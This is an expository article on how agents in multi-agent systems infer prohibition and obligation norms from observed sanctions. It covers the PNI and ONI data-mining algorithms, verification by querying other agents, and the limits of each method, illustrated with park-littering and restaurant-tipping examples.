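# Identifying norms from sanctions and punishment in agent societies

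## Norms, sanctions and the problem facing a newcomer

Norm identification is the task of working out a society's existing rules by watching its members. It comes up in computer science in the study of multi-agent systems, which are groups of independent programs, or agents, that act in a shared environment. An agent that joins a new group often meets rules that nobody has told it about. Punishment is a useful clue to these rules, because when members react badly to something, the newcomer can try to infer the rule from their reaction. However, it can often learn only a little about a rule from a single punishment.

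A software agent new to a virtual restaurant, in an online world such as Second Life, might see a customer order, eat, pay and leave, and then see the waiter shout at the departing customer. The waiter is angry because the customer did not tip, but the newcomer does not know this, even though it watched the whole visit. It cannot rely on its experience of a previous restaurant, because waiters expect a tip in the United States but not in New Zealand.

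### The basic terms

A norm is a rule that members of a society expect one another to follow and whose violation they may sanction. In *The Current State of Normative Agent-Based Systems*, Hollander and Wu (2011) reduced the many uses of the word to any behavioural rule that the majority of a population considers valid. They let the size of that majority depend on the problem. They add that societies enforce norms from outside only until members internalise them, so a newcomer may see no sanctions for a norm that everyone has internalised.

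A prohibition is a norm that forbids an act or a state of affairs, such as dropping litter in a park. An obligation requires one, such as tipping after a meal. Deontic logic, the formal logic of duties and permissions, treats a prohibition as an obligation not to do something, such as a duty not to litter. The two look different to an observer, though, because a person violates a prohibition by doing something and an obligation by failing to do something. A permission allows an act without requiring it. Nobody can violate a permission, so an observer can at best infer one from seeing the act repeatedly go unpunished.

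Conventions are harder to separate from norms. Andrighetto, Conte and Turrini (2007), in *Emergence In the Loop*, use "convention" for a regularity in what a population does at a given time, and describe a norm, intuitively, as a legitimate prescription. Suppose most customers in a restaurant order the soup and most leave a tip. Nobody complains about a customer who orders fish instead, but someone may well complain about one who doesn't tip. An observer who only counts what people do cannot distinguish these cases, which is a large part of why sanctions are appealing as evidence.

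A sanction is a visible negative response to an agent's conduct, such as a rebuke, a fine or a removal. In *Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems*, Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues (2016) define it more widely, as any reaction to the violation of a norm, or to compliance with one, whose main aim is to promote compliance. Under this definition, a thank-you can also be a sanction. Work on norm identification has concentrated on negative sanctions.

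Savarimuthu (2011), in *Mechanisms for norm emergence and norm identification in multi-agent societies*, treats emergence and identification in separate halves of a thesis. Norm emergence concerns how interactions between agents create a shared rule, and norm identification concerns how one agent comes to know a rule that already exists. Both differ from design in advance, where a programmer writes the rules into the agents. The extreme case of design is regimentation, in which the system makes violations impossible. For example, a regimented restaurant would keep its door locked until the customer tipped, so a newcomer would see no punishments to learn from. Identification from sanctions therefore works only where agents can break the rules and some of them do.

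### The inference problem

The observer (the agent trying to identify the norms) has a record of events in the order they happened. Each entry contains a number, an action and the agent or agents involved, and the observer has marked some entries as sanctions. It must find the rule or rules that would explain why the sanctions occurred when they did. In the restaurant, the record might be: customer A arrives, customer B arrives, A orders from the waiter, A eats, A pays, A departs, the waiter sanctions A, B orders. Inferring the tipping norm from this list is difficult for four reasons.

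One difficulty is that any of A's earlier acts could be the offence. Perhaps customers must not pay before the waiter gives some signal. Or perhaps they must not leave so soon after paying, in which case the offence is the sequence of two acts, and neither would be an offence alone. More observations rule out some possibilities but don't settle the question. Suppose that every sanctioned customer paid and then left. Paying and leaving then precede every sanction in the record and seem likely to be the offence, although the customers who committed no offence did both as well.

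The offence may also be missing from the record. A's mistake was an omission, and there is no limit to the things A did not do. A did not tip, but A also did not sing or wash the dishes. To identify the right omission, the observer has to compare the sanctioned customers with the unsanctioned ones and look for something that only the unsanctioned customers did.

The absence of a sanction is also ambiguous. When a customer leaves and nothing happens, the customer may have complied with a norm, there may be no norm, or the customer may have violated one and gone unpunished. Nardin and colleagues describe a case of this last kind. Three neighbours with solar panels, John, Joseph and Mary, pool their output because the local broker pays $0.05 per kilowatt-hour to sellers who supply at least 1,000 kWh a month and only $0.02 to smaller ones. Mary neglects to maintain her panel, it fails, and all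 three get the lower price. John and Joseph could demand compensation. They could also do nothing, because hardware failures are hard to foresee and Mary has been conscientious in the past. An onlooker would then see a broken commitment followed by no reaction.

Some researchers give the absence of punishment a fixed meaning. In the formal model of *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions in decentralized multi-agent settings* (2021), when an agent has the opportunity to punish another, punishing with its next action produces a "disapproval event" and not punishing produces an "approval event". This is a sensible way to get information from the many moments when nobody punishes anyone, but it would also record John's patience with Mary as approval of badly maintained solar panels.

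The last difficulty is that a response may look like a sanction even though no norm has been violated. A waiter can shout out of bad temper, or to extort money from a timid customer. Such responses are non-normative punishments. *Making Sense of Sanctions* (2021), an article on an agent-based model of sanction recognition, states that a sanction, described purely as behaviour, is a form of aggression. Andrighetto and colleagues raised the same worry about theories that use penalties to turn a convention into a norm. They observe that coercion also relies on penalties, so such a theory still has to explain how an agent could tell a norm-based sanction from a threat.

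### An architecture for the observer

Savarimuthu's thesis describes an agent designed to tackle this problem by observing local interactions and sanctions. The agent perceives the events around it and stores them all in a belief base, its general memory. When an event is a sanction, or some other signal that encourages or discourages behaviour, the agent also files it in a separate "special events base". It then checks whether it already holds a norm that would account for the special event, and if it does not, it may run its inference component.

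The agent keeps two lists of norms. Personal norms are its own values, which it may have brought from elsewhere. For example, an agent may think that everyone should tip, wherever they eat. Group norms are the ones it has inferred for the society it is now in. Keeping the lists separate lets an agent believe in tipping and still conclude that diners at a particular restaurant aren't expected to tip.

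The inference component has two parts. The first is a data-mining procedure that searches the stored events for patterns that go with sanctions and proposes candidate norms. The second, norm verification, checks whether these candidates hold, usually by asking a nearby agent. The observer can run the component at intervals rather than after every sanction, and if it finds nothing, it can change its settings or wait for more evidence. It also re-examines its group norms from time to time and deletes any for which it no longer finds evidence of sanctions. This lets it keep up when a society drops a rule, but it cannot distinguish a norm that has lapsed from one that agents now always obey or one whose enforcers have left.

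### Recognising a sanction

All this assumes that the observer can recognize a sanction. In the restaurant, the designer lists yelling and public shaming as sanctions. The architecture relies on some mechanism, perhaps past experience, to distinguish sanctions from ordinary events, but does not specify how that mechanism would work. The 2021 model is built on a similar but stronger assumption, that all agents have common knowledge of which events are sanctioning events.

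According to *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), convention determines whether a sanction expresses approval or disapproval, so agents have to learn this from their surroundings. The theory defines a sanction by its effect on those who hear of it. Roughly, an agent is sensitive to a signal if remembering that a stranger did something and received that signal makes the agent less likely to do the same thing in the same context. By this definition, a raised eyebrow could count as a sanction, while a raised voice would not if it changed nobody's later conduct.

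An observer must know what counts as a sanction before it can learn norms from sanctions, but a newcomer may already have this knowledge from a similar society. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) notes that conventions about what counts as approval or disapproval generally have a larger scope than conventions about which acts deserve it. People also seem to largely agree on who is sanctioning whom and for what. If so, a traveller from the next town already understands that shouting expresses disapproval and needs to learn only which acts provoke it. Assuming that a newcomer can recognise sanctions is therefore fairly safe for an agent that moves between restaurants in one culture, but much less safe for one that enters a society with its own institutions. In medieval Iceland, an example from the same work, centralised courts labelled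 offences and determined guilt, while enforcement was decentralised. An observer who saw only the enforcement and didn't know about the court could easily mistake a legal penalty for a private attack.

Sanctions can also take forms other than shouts and fines. Nardin and colleagues classify them along six dimensions, which they illustrate with their energy-trading scenario.

| Dimension | Possible values | Examples |
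|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Punishment, reward, incapacitation, guidance, enablement | A regulator bars a broker from new contracts for up to 30 days (incapacitation) |
| Issuer | Formal or informal | A regulator fines an energy provider 1 to 5% of its monthly profit; customers spread bad reports of a broker |
| Locus | Self-directed or other-directed | Mary blames herself; John and Joseph ask her for compensation |
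| Mode | Direct or indirect | A fine; a warning to others that Mary is unreliable |
| Polarity | Positive or negative | Praise for a neighbour who steps in to help; a demand for compensation |
| Discernability | Noticeable or unnoticeable | Thanks given in person; a private decision to trust Mary less |

Several of these forms are useless to an observer because there is nothing to see. Guilt is internal to the violator, and another person's private loss of trust becomes visible only later, if ever, when John declines to form another partnership with Mary. By then the maintenance failure may be months old, and the refusal will look like an ordinary choice of business partner. Nardin and colleagues note that a person may prefer an unnoticeable sanction to avoid retaliation.

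Their category of unnoticeable sanctions depends on what the target can perceive, but a bystander may perceive more or less than the target. If Joseph gossips to a newcomer that Mary is unreliable, Mary may never find out, but the newcomer learns of the sanction and perhaps the reason for it. An observer that can register only shouts and fines will miss norms enforced through damage to reputation, and may conclude that no such norms exist.

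The forms of sanction also differ in how much they reveal about the norm. An onlooker who hears a shout learns only that somebody objects to something. Guidance, such as the suggestion that Mary have her panel serviced regularly, comes close to stating the norm. Nardin and colleagues cite simulations by Andrighetto and Villatoro that compared only penalising violators with penalising them and also signalling that a norm existed. The second strategy promoted compliance more effectively. Enforcers who want others to follow a norm therefore have some reason to make their sanctions easy to interpret, though they need not do so.

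### Listening for norms

A different approach treats talk as evidence from the start. EMIL ("EMergence In the Loop"), a three-year project funded by the European Commission, aimed to simulate how new norms arise and how they then enter the minds of a society's members, which its researchers call immergence. *The Immergence of Norms in Agent Worlds* (Conte, Andrighetto and Campennì, 2009) defines norms as prescriptive commands that agents recognise, represent and reason about. On the project's account, to recognise a norm an agent must come to believe that there is a norm prohibiting or requiring something. It must also believe that the norm applies to agents like itself, and even then it may decide to disobey.

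Troitzsch, in *Simulating Collaborative Writing*, lists the parts of the EMIL agent. A norm recogniser receives messages and interprets them using a "normative frame". An adoption engine turns the contents of the frame into goals, a decision maker turns goals into intentions, and a planner works out the actions. The input includes what other agents do as well as what they say, since an agent can convey a normative belief through its actions. In the restaurant, an EMIL agent could therefore learn the tipping norm by hearing a customer say that one must tip here and seeing other customers leave money on the table, without waiting for anyone to be sanctioned.

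Identifying a norm involves more than copying the majority. Andrighetto, Campennì and colleagues (2009), in *Normal = Normative?*, ran simulations in which a barrier suddenly stopped agents from moving between social settings. Agents with a norm-recognition module could then form new normative beliefs, and so generate new norms, regardless of which actions were most frequent. In related simulations, agents that moved between settings and merely imitated one another never settled on one behaviour, whereas agents with the module did. In an early version of the module, however, the weight of a normative belief could only grow as the agent stored more instances of it, so some norms became strong enough to interfere unduly with the agent's decisions.

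An agent that listens can pick up norms that everyone obeys, which an agent that watches for sanctions cannot. But it may mistake an ordinary command for a norm. "You must give me your seat" may express a rule of the house or the wish of one rude customer, and Andrighetto and colleagues accept that the binding force of an order does not distinguish the two. They think the difference lies in the source of the command, but in 2007 they left what makes a source normative as an open question for the project.

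Savarimuthu's observer also consults other agents, but only after it has inferred candidate norms from the sanctions it has seen. It can then ask about a specific norm, such as whether one must tip after paying, instead of asking for a list of all the norms. A dishonest neighbour can still confirm a false candidate, but it can less easily persuade the observer to accept a norm for which the observer has recorded no evidence.

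## Finding prohibitions in the events that precede a sanction

The Prohibition Norm Identification (PNI) algorithm is the data-mining part of Savarimuthu's architecture, specialised for norms that forbid an act. It gathers the acts that came shortly before each sanction, counts how often each one appears, and proposes the frequent ones as candidate norms. Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues described an early version, called Candidate Norm Inference, in *Norm Identification in Multi-agent Societies* (2010). The full version is in *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* (online 2012, print 2013). Its main example is a public park where visitors can move, eat and litter, and a few of them shout at anyone who litters.

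### Cutting the record into episodes

An observer can't examine everything that happened in the park, so it limits how many recent time steps it remembers (the history length) and how many acts before a sanction it considers (the window size). The main park experiment uses a history length of 20 steps and a window size of three acts.

Suppose the observer watches two visitors, A and B. A eats, litters and then moves three times. B eats, moves twice, sanctions A at the fourth time step and then moves again. The observer assumes that A did something wrong before the fourth step, so it extracts what A had done by then: eat, litter, move. This sequence is an event episode, written elm, with one letter for each act. The episode leaves out B's eating and moving, and everything A did from the sanction onwards.

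The observer repeats this for every sanction in its history. The worked example in *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* has ten episodes that ended in a sanction: elm, lel, mel, ele, ele, lel, eel, mel, elm and ele. The list leaves out visitors whom nobody sanctioned, even if the observer saw them eat and litter.

### Finding the frequent sequences

PNI searches the episodes by association rule mining, a family of methods for finding things that tend to occur together in a database. The usual example is a shop working out what percentage of customers who buy nappies also buy beer. Apriori, a well-known algorithm of this kind, ignores order, so it would not distinguish eating and then littering from littering and then eating. WINEPI, which dates from 1997, finds frequent episodes in a sequence of events and takes their order into account, but it does not build sequences in which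 the same event repeats. The PNI researchers modified it to allow repeats because a newcomer doesn't know whether the punishers object to any litter or only to a second piece.

The algorithm scores each sequence by its occurrence probability, which in the worked example is the share of episodes that contain the sequence. The observer chooses a norm identification threshold and accepts as a candidate norm any sequence that scores at least that much. The printed formula for occurrence probability, however, divides by the total number of events rather than the number of episodes. Applied to the 30 acts in these ten episodes, it would give eating 47% and littering 40%, so neither would reach a threshold of 50%.

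With a threshold of 50%, the observer first tests single acts. Eating and littering each occur in all ten episodes and pass, while moving occurs in only four and fails. In the second round the observer combines the acts that passed into the pairs ee, el, le and ll. The pair el occurs in every episode and le in five, so both pass, but ee occurs in one and ll in none, so both fail. In the third round the observer tests ele and lel, which occur in three and two episodes, and both fail. The search ends there because the window holds only three acts. Building each round from the sequences that passed the last one reduces the number of tests without missing any sequence that would pass, since a sequence can't occur in more episodes than the shorter sequences inside it.

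| Sequence | Episodes containing it | Lowest threshold tried that excludes it |
|---|---|---|
| e (eat) | 100% | None |
| l (litter) | 100% | None |
| el | 100% | None |
| le | 50% | 100% |
| m (move) | 40% | 50% |
| ele | 30% | 50% |
| lel | 20% | 25% |
| ee | 10% | 25% |
| ll | 0% | 25% |

The observer therefore has four candidates at a threshold of 50% (e, l, el and le) and three at 100% (e, l and el). At 25%, it would also suspect that people are punished for moving.

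These percentages count only consecutive acts. The score for ee is 10% because eel is the only episode in which the visitor eats twice in a row. The visitor also eats twice in the three ele episodes, and counting those would raise the score to 40%. The restriction matters more for littering. Repetition was allowed in order to catch rules such as "one piece of litter is fine, two are not". The visitor litters twice in both lel episodes, but ll scores zero because the visitor eats in between.

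### Why eating looks like an offence

In the park scenario, the punishers object to littering, but eating scores just as high because it is common in parks. Raising the threshold wouldn't exclude eating, which already scores 100%. The PNI algorithm estimates how often a sanction is preceded by a given act, P(act | sanction), but a newcomer who wants to avoid sanctions needs to know how often the act is followed by one, P(sanction | act). These can be very different for an act that everybody performs.

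An invented example shows how the observer could correct this. Of 100 visitors, all eat and 40 then litter. The punishers sanction ten of the litterers and nobody else.

| What the visitors did | Number of visitors | Number sanctioned | Share of all sanctions | Sanction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ate | 100 | 10 | 100% | 10% |
| Littered | 40 | 10 | 100% | 25% |
| Ate without littering | 60 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

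PNI uses only the ten sanctioned visitors, so it gives eating and littering the same perfect score. An observer that also counts the other 90 gets a sanction rate of 10% after eating and 25% after littering. The last row is the most informative because it shows that eating on its own never led to a sanction. This is very unlikely to be luck, since ten visitors picked at random would all be litterers only about once in 20,000 times.

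The correction has limits. Everyone who littered had also eaten, so the sanction rate for eating and then littering is also 25%, and the observer can't tell whether the norm forbids all littering or only littering after a meal. To find out, it would have to see whether someone who litters without having eaten is sanctioned. The sanction rate also depends on how often punishers respond to violations, and here 30 of the 40 litterers went unpunished. A low rate therefore doesn't show that an act is allowed, unless the observer has seen the act many times and can compare its rate with those of other acts.

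The observer already has the data for this correction, since the architecture stores all events in its belief base, but PNI discards those that don't precede a sanction when it builds the episodes. The researchers suggest that a future system could report to a human user how often littering is punished, as a measure of the norm's strength. Using the same rate to choose between candidate norms would have been at least as valuable.

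In his doctoral thesis, *Using Event Calculus for Normative Reasoning of BDI agents*, written largely in reply to this line of work, Alrawagfeh (2015) uses the unsanctioned acts directly. His observer keeps a queue of up to eight recent events for each agent it can see. When a queue fills up without a sanction, the observer proposes the acts that recur in it as candidate permissions. In the park, eating would soon become a candidate permission. Once the observer confirms that an act is permitted, it deletes any prohibition on the same act.

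However, littering would also be treated as innocent if most litterers escape sanction. Alrawagfeh tested the method in a simulated restaurant where a supervisor sanctions every customer who breaks a rule, so an unsanctioned act really is innocent. At the invented park's 25% enforcement rate, a habitual litterer could easily fill a queue without being sanctioned.

PNI's threshold can also make the observer miss a real prohibition. Suppose a society forbids five unrelated acts, each accounts for a fifth of the sanctions, and sanctioned agents rarely commit two of them within one window. Each offence then precedes only about 20% of sanctions and fails a 50% threshold, while an everyday act such as moving may pass it. The observer can lower the threshold when it finds nothing (by five percentage points at a time in the experiments), but each reduction also lets in more harmless acts. Alrawagfeh's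 version instead accepts any sequence that preceded at least two sanctions.

### Asking another agent

The mining stage can't separate eating from littering, so the observer does this during norm verification by asking a neighbour about each candidate in turn. In the worked example, it starts with eating. If the neighbour says that eating is not prohibited, the observer asks about littering. Even if the neighbour confirms a prohibition, the observer goes through the rest of the list, because the park may have other norms.

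*Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* reports a simulation of both stages with 100 agents moving around a grid. Fifty of them never litter, 46 do, and the remaining four never litter and punish those who do. For one of the agents, the mining stage gave these results:

| Threshold | Candidates | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | e, l, el, le, lel, ee, eel | 7 |
| 50% | e, l, el, le, lel | 5 |
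| 100% | e, l, el | 3 |

Eating again scores 100%, although these punishers punish only littering. All seven scores are multiples of a quarter and exactly match what the agent would get from four episodes, three of them lel and one eel. An observer with so few cases is likely to find several sequences that precede every sanction, and more cases of the same kind wouldn't rule out eating as a prohibited act.

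The simulation then compared two rules about whom an agent may ask to confirm a norm. It took until iteration 91 for all agents to identify the norm when they could ask only punishers, but only until iteration 7 when they could ask any agent that already knew it. Under the second rule, only the four punishers can confirm the norm at first, but every agent they inform can then inform others, and the 96 non-punishers are much easier to encounter.

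This comparison comes from a single sample run, and it measures how fast agents agree rather than how reliable their answers are. All the confirmations go back to the same four punishers, so a newcomer who asks three neighbours may be hearing one punisher's opinion three times, and a false norm would spread the same way. The punishers in this model act on their personal norms, and nearly half the population litters, so when a punisher confirms that littering is prohibited, the observer can be certain only that this punisher will punish it.

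In *Norm mining, identification, and detection*, a review of 35 studies, Alcaraz, Mualla and colleagues (2026) note that frequency-based methods tend to misidentify individual habits as group norms when there are few agents to observe. They recommend the approach PNI uses, in which an agent observes others to collect candidate norms, then interacts with them to settle the uncertain ones. This verification can correct false positives from the mining stage, but it can't recover a norm that mining missed, because the observer won't ask about it.

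### Remembering norms from earlier visits

An agent that travels between societies can save time by recording the norms it finds in each. When it returns to a society, it can immediately ask whether the old norm still holds, instead of waiting to see sanctions and mining them again. In a simulation of 200 iterations, on average 77% of the agents in a society had identified its norm when they kept such records, compared with 47% when they did not.

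The researchers point out that an agent's record of norms may be of little use if the punishers move between societies, since the norms then change with them, or if there are so many societies that the agent seldom returns to one. Memory also makes verification more important, because an agent that remembers a norm skips the evidence of sanctions and relies entirely on what its new neighbours tell it.

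### Informants who lie

Mining candidate norms before asking neighbours about them gives the observer some protection against neighbours who lie, but the researchers concede that it doesn't solve the problem. The protection is particularly weak for eating, which is on the candidate list by mistake. A visitor who wants the picnic tables to himself could falsely confirm that eating is prohibited, and the observer's own records would appear to support his claim.

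They also suggest that the observer could test a candidate by doing the suspect act and watching for a reaction. The observer would then not need to trust anyone, and they expect this to solve the lying problem. But it would have to break the norms it is trying to learn, and one test may prove little. If punishers catch a quarter of litterers, an agent that drops a wrapper has a 75% chance of going unpunished. It would have to litter 11 times before the chance of going unpunished every time fell below 5%. They also propose that the agent pass its candidates to the human it works for, who would decide which ones are norms. This works only if the human knows the society better than the agent does.

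Asking several agents is an easier precaution. Alrawagfeh's observer picks three agents at random and accepts the majority answer. If one in five informants lies, independently of the others, this cuts the chance of a wrong answer from 20% to about 10%. Taking a majority doesn't help when the informants all have the same reason to lie.

Alrawagfeh argues that an agent that asks whether an action is allowed may be lied to. In his example, an agent called Fan asks an agent called Thermo whether it is allowed to open the window. Thermo can infer that Fan wants the window open. If Thermo wants that too, it can falsely say that nothing forbids it, so that Thermo gets fresh air and only Fan is punished.

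His alternative is to ask other agents to do the act themselves. The observer sends out a call for proposals, a standard message by which one software agent invites others to bid for a task. If most of them refuse, the observer concludes that the act is prohibited. To confirm that an act is permitted, it looks for a majority willing to bid. In either case it rejects every offer, since it never wanted the task done. Thermo now has less reason to mislead, because Thermo itself would face the sanction.

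Alrawagfeh compared direct questions with invitations to bid in a simulated restaurant that prohibited dropping things, smoking and yelling. Ten of the 20 customers had no concept of a norm and couldn't answer a direct question about one. Over ten runs, an observer that asked directly needed an average of 165.5 events to identify all three prohibitions, while one that invited bids needed 43.4. This large improvement came from getting answers from agents that don't understand norms. The experiment included no agents that set out to deceive, so it didn't test whether bidding works against agents that lie.

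Bids can also be misleading for other reasons. A customer may refuse to eat a second dinner because he is full, or agree to smoke because the fee is worth more to him than the fine. The method also requires a small deception by the observer, and agents that never win the contract may eventually stop bidding.

### Sanctions that arrive late

PNI works best when punishment follows quickly. If B had waited until the sixth time step to shout at A, the window would have contained only mmm, and the observer would have suspected that A was being punished for moving too much. *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* gives the example of a driver who gets a speeding ticket two days after the offence. By then the offence may no longer be in the observer's history, in which case the method fails.

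The researchers reply that they designed the method for social norms, and that most violations of these bring an immediate reaction, such as a shout or a shake of the head. This seems right for litter in a park but less so for offences that people discover later, such as an unpaid bill. The researchers also suggest that an agent could record only key events, which would give it a coarser history that reaches further back. But the agent would then have to decide which events are important before it knows what the norms are.

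A longer window creates its own problems. Three possible acts can form 39 sequences of up to three acts, but 88,572 sequences of up to ten. The algorithm avoids most of these by extending only the sequences it kept in the previous round. However, longer episodes also contain more ordinary behaviour, so more harmless acts will turn up before every sanction. Widening the window to catch late sanctions therefore makes the problem with eating worse, unless the observer also compares sanctioned with unsanctioned visitors.

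### Mining rewards and penalties together

A group led by Mahmoud developed a related family of miners for what they call a visitor agent. In *A norms mining approach to norms detection in multi-agent systems* (Mahmoud, Ahmad and colleagues, 2012), the visitor draws on whichever of three sources are available: the host system's log file, its own interactions with local agents, and its observations of their behavior. A log could help with several of PNI's weaknesses. It may go back further than the visitor's own memory, which would help with late sanctions, and if it includes agents that nobody punished, the visitor could use it to calculate sanction rates. But a host system may not let an unfamiliar agent read its log.

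*Obligation and Prohibition Norms Mining Algorithm for normative multi-agent systems* (Mahmoud, Ahmad and colleagues, 2013) describes a single procedure for finding both obligations and prohibitions. The visiting agent formats and filters the data, extracts the exceptional events, meaning those that bring a reward or a penalty, and identifies the norms from them. PNI uses only punishments, although its designers say the same process could handle rewards. Rewards are useful because they show what an agent did right. If others thank someone for carrying a wrapper to the bin, the visiting agent learns what to do with its own wrapper, which it might not learn from seeing a litterer shouted at.

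Mahmoud and colleagues demonstrated their algorithm on a typical scenario, which shows how it works but not how often it would be right in a society with careless or dishonest enforcers. It can also make the same error as PNI because it starts from exceptional events, and common acts will precede both rewards and penalties.

The PNI researchers recommend that a miner looking for both obligations and prohibitions identify the obligations first, to avoid false prohibitions. In the restaurant with the tipping norm, every sanctioned customer has ordered, eaten and paid, so PNI would propose prohibitions on all three. A miner that already knows about the obligation to tip can attribute those sanctions to the missing tip and leave them out when it searches for prohibitions.

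## Finding obligations when a sanction follows a missing act

When a waiter shouts at a customer for not tipping, the Prohibition Norm Identification (PNI) algorithm can't identify the missing tip as the cause, because association rule mining finds patterns only among events that happened. To find the missing act, the observer has to compare what sanctioned and unsanctioned customers did.

The Obligation Norm Inference (ONI) algorithm makes this comparison, using the unsanctioned episodes that PNI discards. *A data mining approach to identify obligation norms in agent societies* (Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues) described an early version for online auctions, where the winning bidder must pay for the item. A later version deals with tipping in a restaurant. Savarimuthu (2010) published the simulation model in *Obligation norm identification in multi-agent societies*.

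### Comparing sanctioned and unsanctioned visits

Suppose the observer has recorded these six visits (an invented example). Some records begin partway through a meal because the observer's memory is short.

| Customer | Recorded acts | Sanctioned? |
|---|---|---|
| A | order, eat, pay, depart | Yes |
| B | eat, pay, depart | Yes |
| C | pay, depart | Yes |
| D | order, eat, pay, tip, depart | No |
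| E | pay, tip, depart | No |
| F | arrive, order, eat | No |

The observer separates the sanctioned episodes from the others and then searches the sanctioned ones for common sequences, using the same modified version of WINEPI as PNI. With a threshold of 100%, it finds pay, depart, and pay followed by depart. ONI uses this shared sequence to locate the part of the visit where an act may be missing, whereas PNI would propose prohibitions on paying and departing at this point.

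Next, the observer looks for unsanctioned episodes that contain the same sequence. D and E both paid and later departed, so it keeps their episodes. F is still eating and may tip later, so the observer sets that episode aside. Other acts may come between paying and departing, because if the algorithm required the two to be consecutive, it would miss anything that customers should do between them.

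Finally, the observer mines the episodes of D and E for longer sequences that contain "pay, depart", and applies a second threshold. "Pay, tip, depart" occurs in both episodes and scores 100%, while "eat, pay, tip, depart" occurs only in D's and scores 50%. If the second threshold is also 100%, the observer keeps only "pay, tip, depart". This sequence adds a tip to "pay, depart", so the candidate norm is an obligation to tip after paying. The observer then asks a neighbour to confirm it, as in PNI.

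The observer repeats the last two steps for every shared sequence, including "pay" alone and "depart" alone. This produces overlapping candidates, such as "pay, tip" and "tip, depart", that describe the same norm in different ways.

### Results in the simulated restaurant

The researchers tested ONI in a virtual restaurant with 50 agents: 25 customers who tip, 21 who don't, and four waiters who sanction some of the non-tippers. In one experiment, they varied the window size and recorded the results of 20 inference rounds for each size.

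| Window size | Rounds in which tipping was the only candidate | Average candidates per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | About 4 |
| 2 | 30% | More than 2 |
| 3 | 55% | Fewer than 2 |
| 5 | 85% | 1 |

With a window of one, tipping was among several candidates in another 65% of rounds, and the observer missed it in the remaining 30%. Norm verification can help only with the 65%. The 85% figure comes from 17 of 20 rounds. Even if the rounds were independent, a sample this small would be compatible with a true rate between about 62% and 97%.

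A wider window helped here, although it made PNI's problem with eating worse, probably because a longer sanctioned sequence is more specific. If the observer knows only that the sanctioned customers departed, anything that other customers do before departing could be the missing act. The simulated restaurant also contains little irrelevant behaviour, since a customer can only arrive, order, eat, pay, tip and depart. Widening the window from five to ten made no further difference because at most five acts can precede a sanction. In a busier restaurant, where customers also chat and take phone calls, a wide window might add as much noise as information.

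The two thresholds strongly affect how many candidates the observer must verify. It generated nine candidates with both thresholds at 100%, 35 with only the second lowered to 50%, 37 with only the first lowered to 50%, and 57 with both lowered. Even nine is far more than the observer generated in the window experiment, so the two experiments presumably differed in other settings.

Strict thresholds reduce the number of questions, but they work poorly when waiters overlook some violations. If a customer leaves without tipping and nobody objects, the visit counts as an unsanctioned episode. "Pay, tip, depart" then no longer occurs in every unsanctioned episode that contains "pay, depart", so a second threshold of 100% excludes it.

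The researchers also let the observer adjust the length of its memory. It remembered five more time steps whenever it failed to find a norm, up to a maximum of 50, and tried a shorter memory once it succeeded. An observer with this adaptive memory found the tipping norm in 28 inference rounds, compared with 99 for one whose memory was fixed at five steps. This comparison favors the adaptive version, because five steps is a very short memory when a customer might spend ten steps eating. The adaptive memory had no significant advantage over longer fixed memories.

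ONI also recovers some of the routine around the norm, which the researchers call the normative protocol. With a window of three, the observer identified "eat, pay, tip, depart" about 88% of the time. This is useful to a newcomer, who needs to know when to tip as well as whether to. However, the algorithm doesn't identify which parts of the routine are obligatory. In one example, the researchers treat paying after eating as an obligation, but then concede that it has more to do with the restaurant's protocol than with a norm.

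### Habits that look like obligations

The auction example shows how other acts can be mistaken for obligations. Three of the ten recorded episodes end in a sanction, and in all three the sanctioned bidder had bid and then won. Six of the seven unsanctioned episodes also contain a bid followed by a win. In those six, five bidders then paid (83%) and three received an item (50%). With a threshold of 50%, the observer therefore proposes obligations both to pay for the item and to receive it. Receiving the item is only a consequence of paying, so it is also missing from the sanctioned episodes, where the bidders did not pay.

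One flaw in ONI is that it doesn't check whether the sanctioned agents omitted the act it proposes as an obligation. For example, "receive, bid, win" also scores 50%, which suggests that bidders must receive an item before they bid for the next. Two of the three sanctioned bidders had done this, so omitting it can't be why they were sanctioned. A check would be easy to add and would remove this candidate. It would keep the obligation to receive an item after winning, because none of the sanctioned bidders had done that.

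Habits cause a similar problem. Suppose 100 customers eat, pay and leave, and the waiters sanction half of those who don't tip. Tippers also tend to order dessert, perhaps because they have more money. The numbers below are invented.

| What the customers did | Number of customers | Number sanctioned |
|---|---|---|
| Tipped and had dessert | 48 | 0 |
| Tipped without dessert | 12 | 0 |
| Had dessert without tipping | 8 | 4 |
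| Neither | 32 | 16 |

Of the 80 unsanctioned customers, 60 tipped (75%) and 52 had dessert (65%). With a second threshold of 50%, ONI would propose both as obligations. At 70%, ONI would propose only tipping, but the observer cannot know that 70% is the right threshold. At 100%, ONI would propose neither.

The observer could tell which act is obligatory by comparing sanction rates in the same record. Among customers who had dessert and among those who skipped it, half of the non-tippers were sanctioned and none of the tippers were. Dessert therefore makes no difference once the observer takes tipping into account. This comparison works only if some customers do one without the other. If all tippers had dessert and nobody else did, the observer would have to ask somebody, or leave a tip without ordering dessert and see whether a sanction followed.

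People can also use what they know about motives. In an example from *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms* (2019), onlookers who see someone picking up trash from a sidewalk infer that the person is more likely to feel obliged to keep the street clean than to enjoy the task. By the same reasoning, having dessert needs no norm to explain it, but giving money away after paying the bill is harder to explain without one. ONI treats the two acts alike because it has no information about what customers enjoy. Knowledge of motives isn't conclusive, though, because some customers tip out of generosity.

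Hidden sanctions, such as damage to a violator's reputation, can also distort the comparison. Savarimuthu (2011) concedes in *Norm Learning in Multi-agent Societies* that they make norms difficult to mine. They reduce the number of sanctions available to ONI and can also cause it to treat violations as compliance. If a waiter says nothing to a non-tipper but serves him slowly on his next visit, the observer records the first visit as unsanctioned and counts the non-tipper among the customers whose behaviour is supposed to show compliance.

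### When everyone complies or nobody does

ONI works only if the observer sees both compliance and sanctioned violations. There are no sanctions to explain if every customer tips. If nobody tips, the observer could watch waiters shout at hundreds of customers without considering a tip, because no episode contains one. It would consider tipping only if it had seen it elsewhere or a neighbour had volunteered the information.

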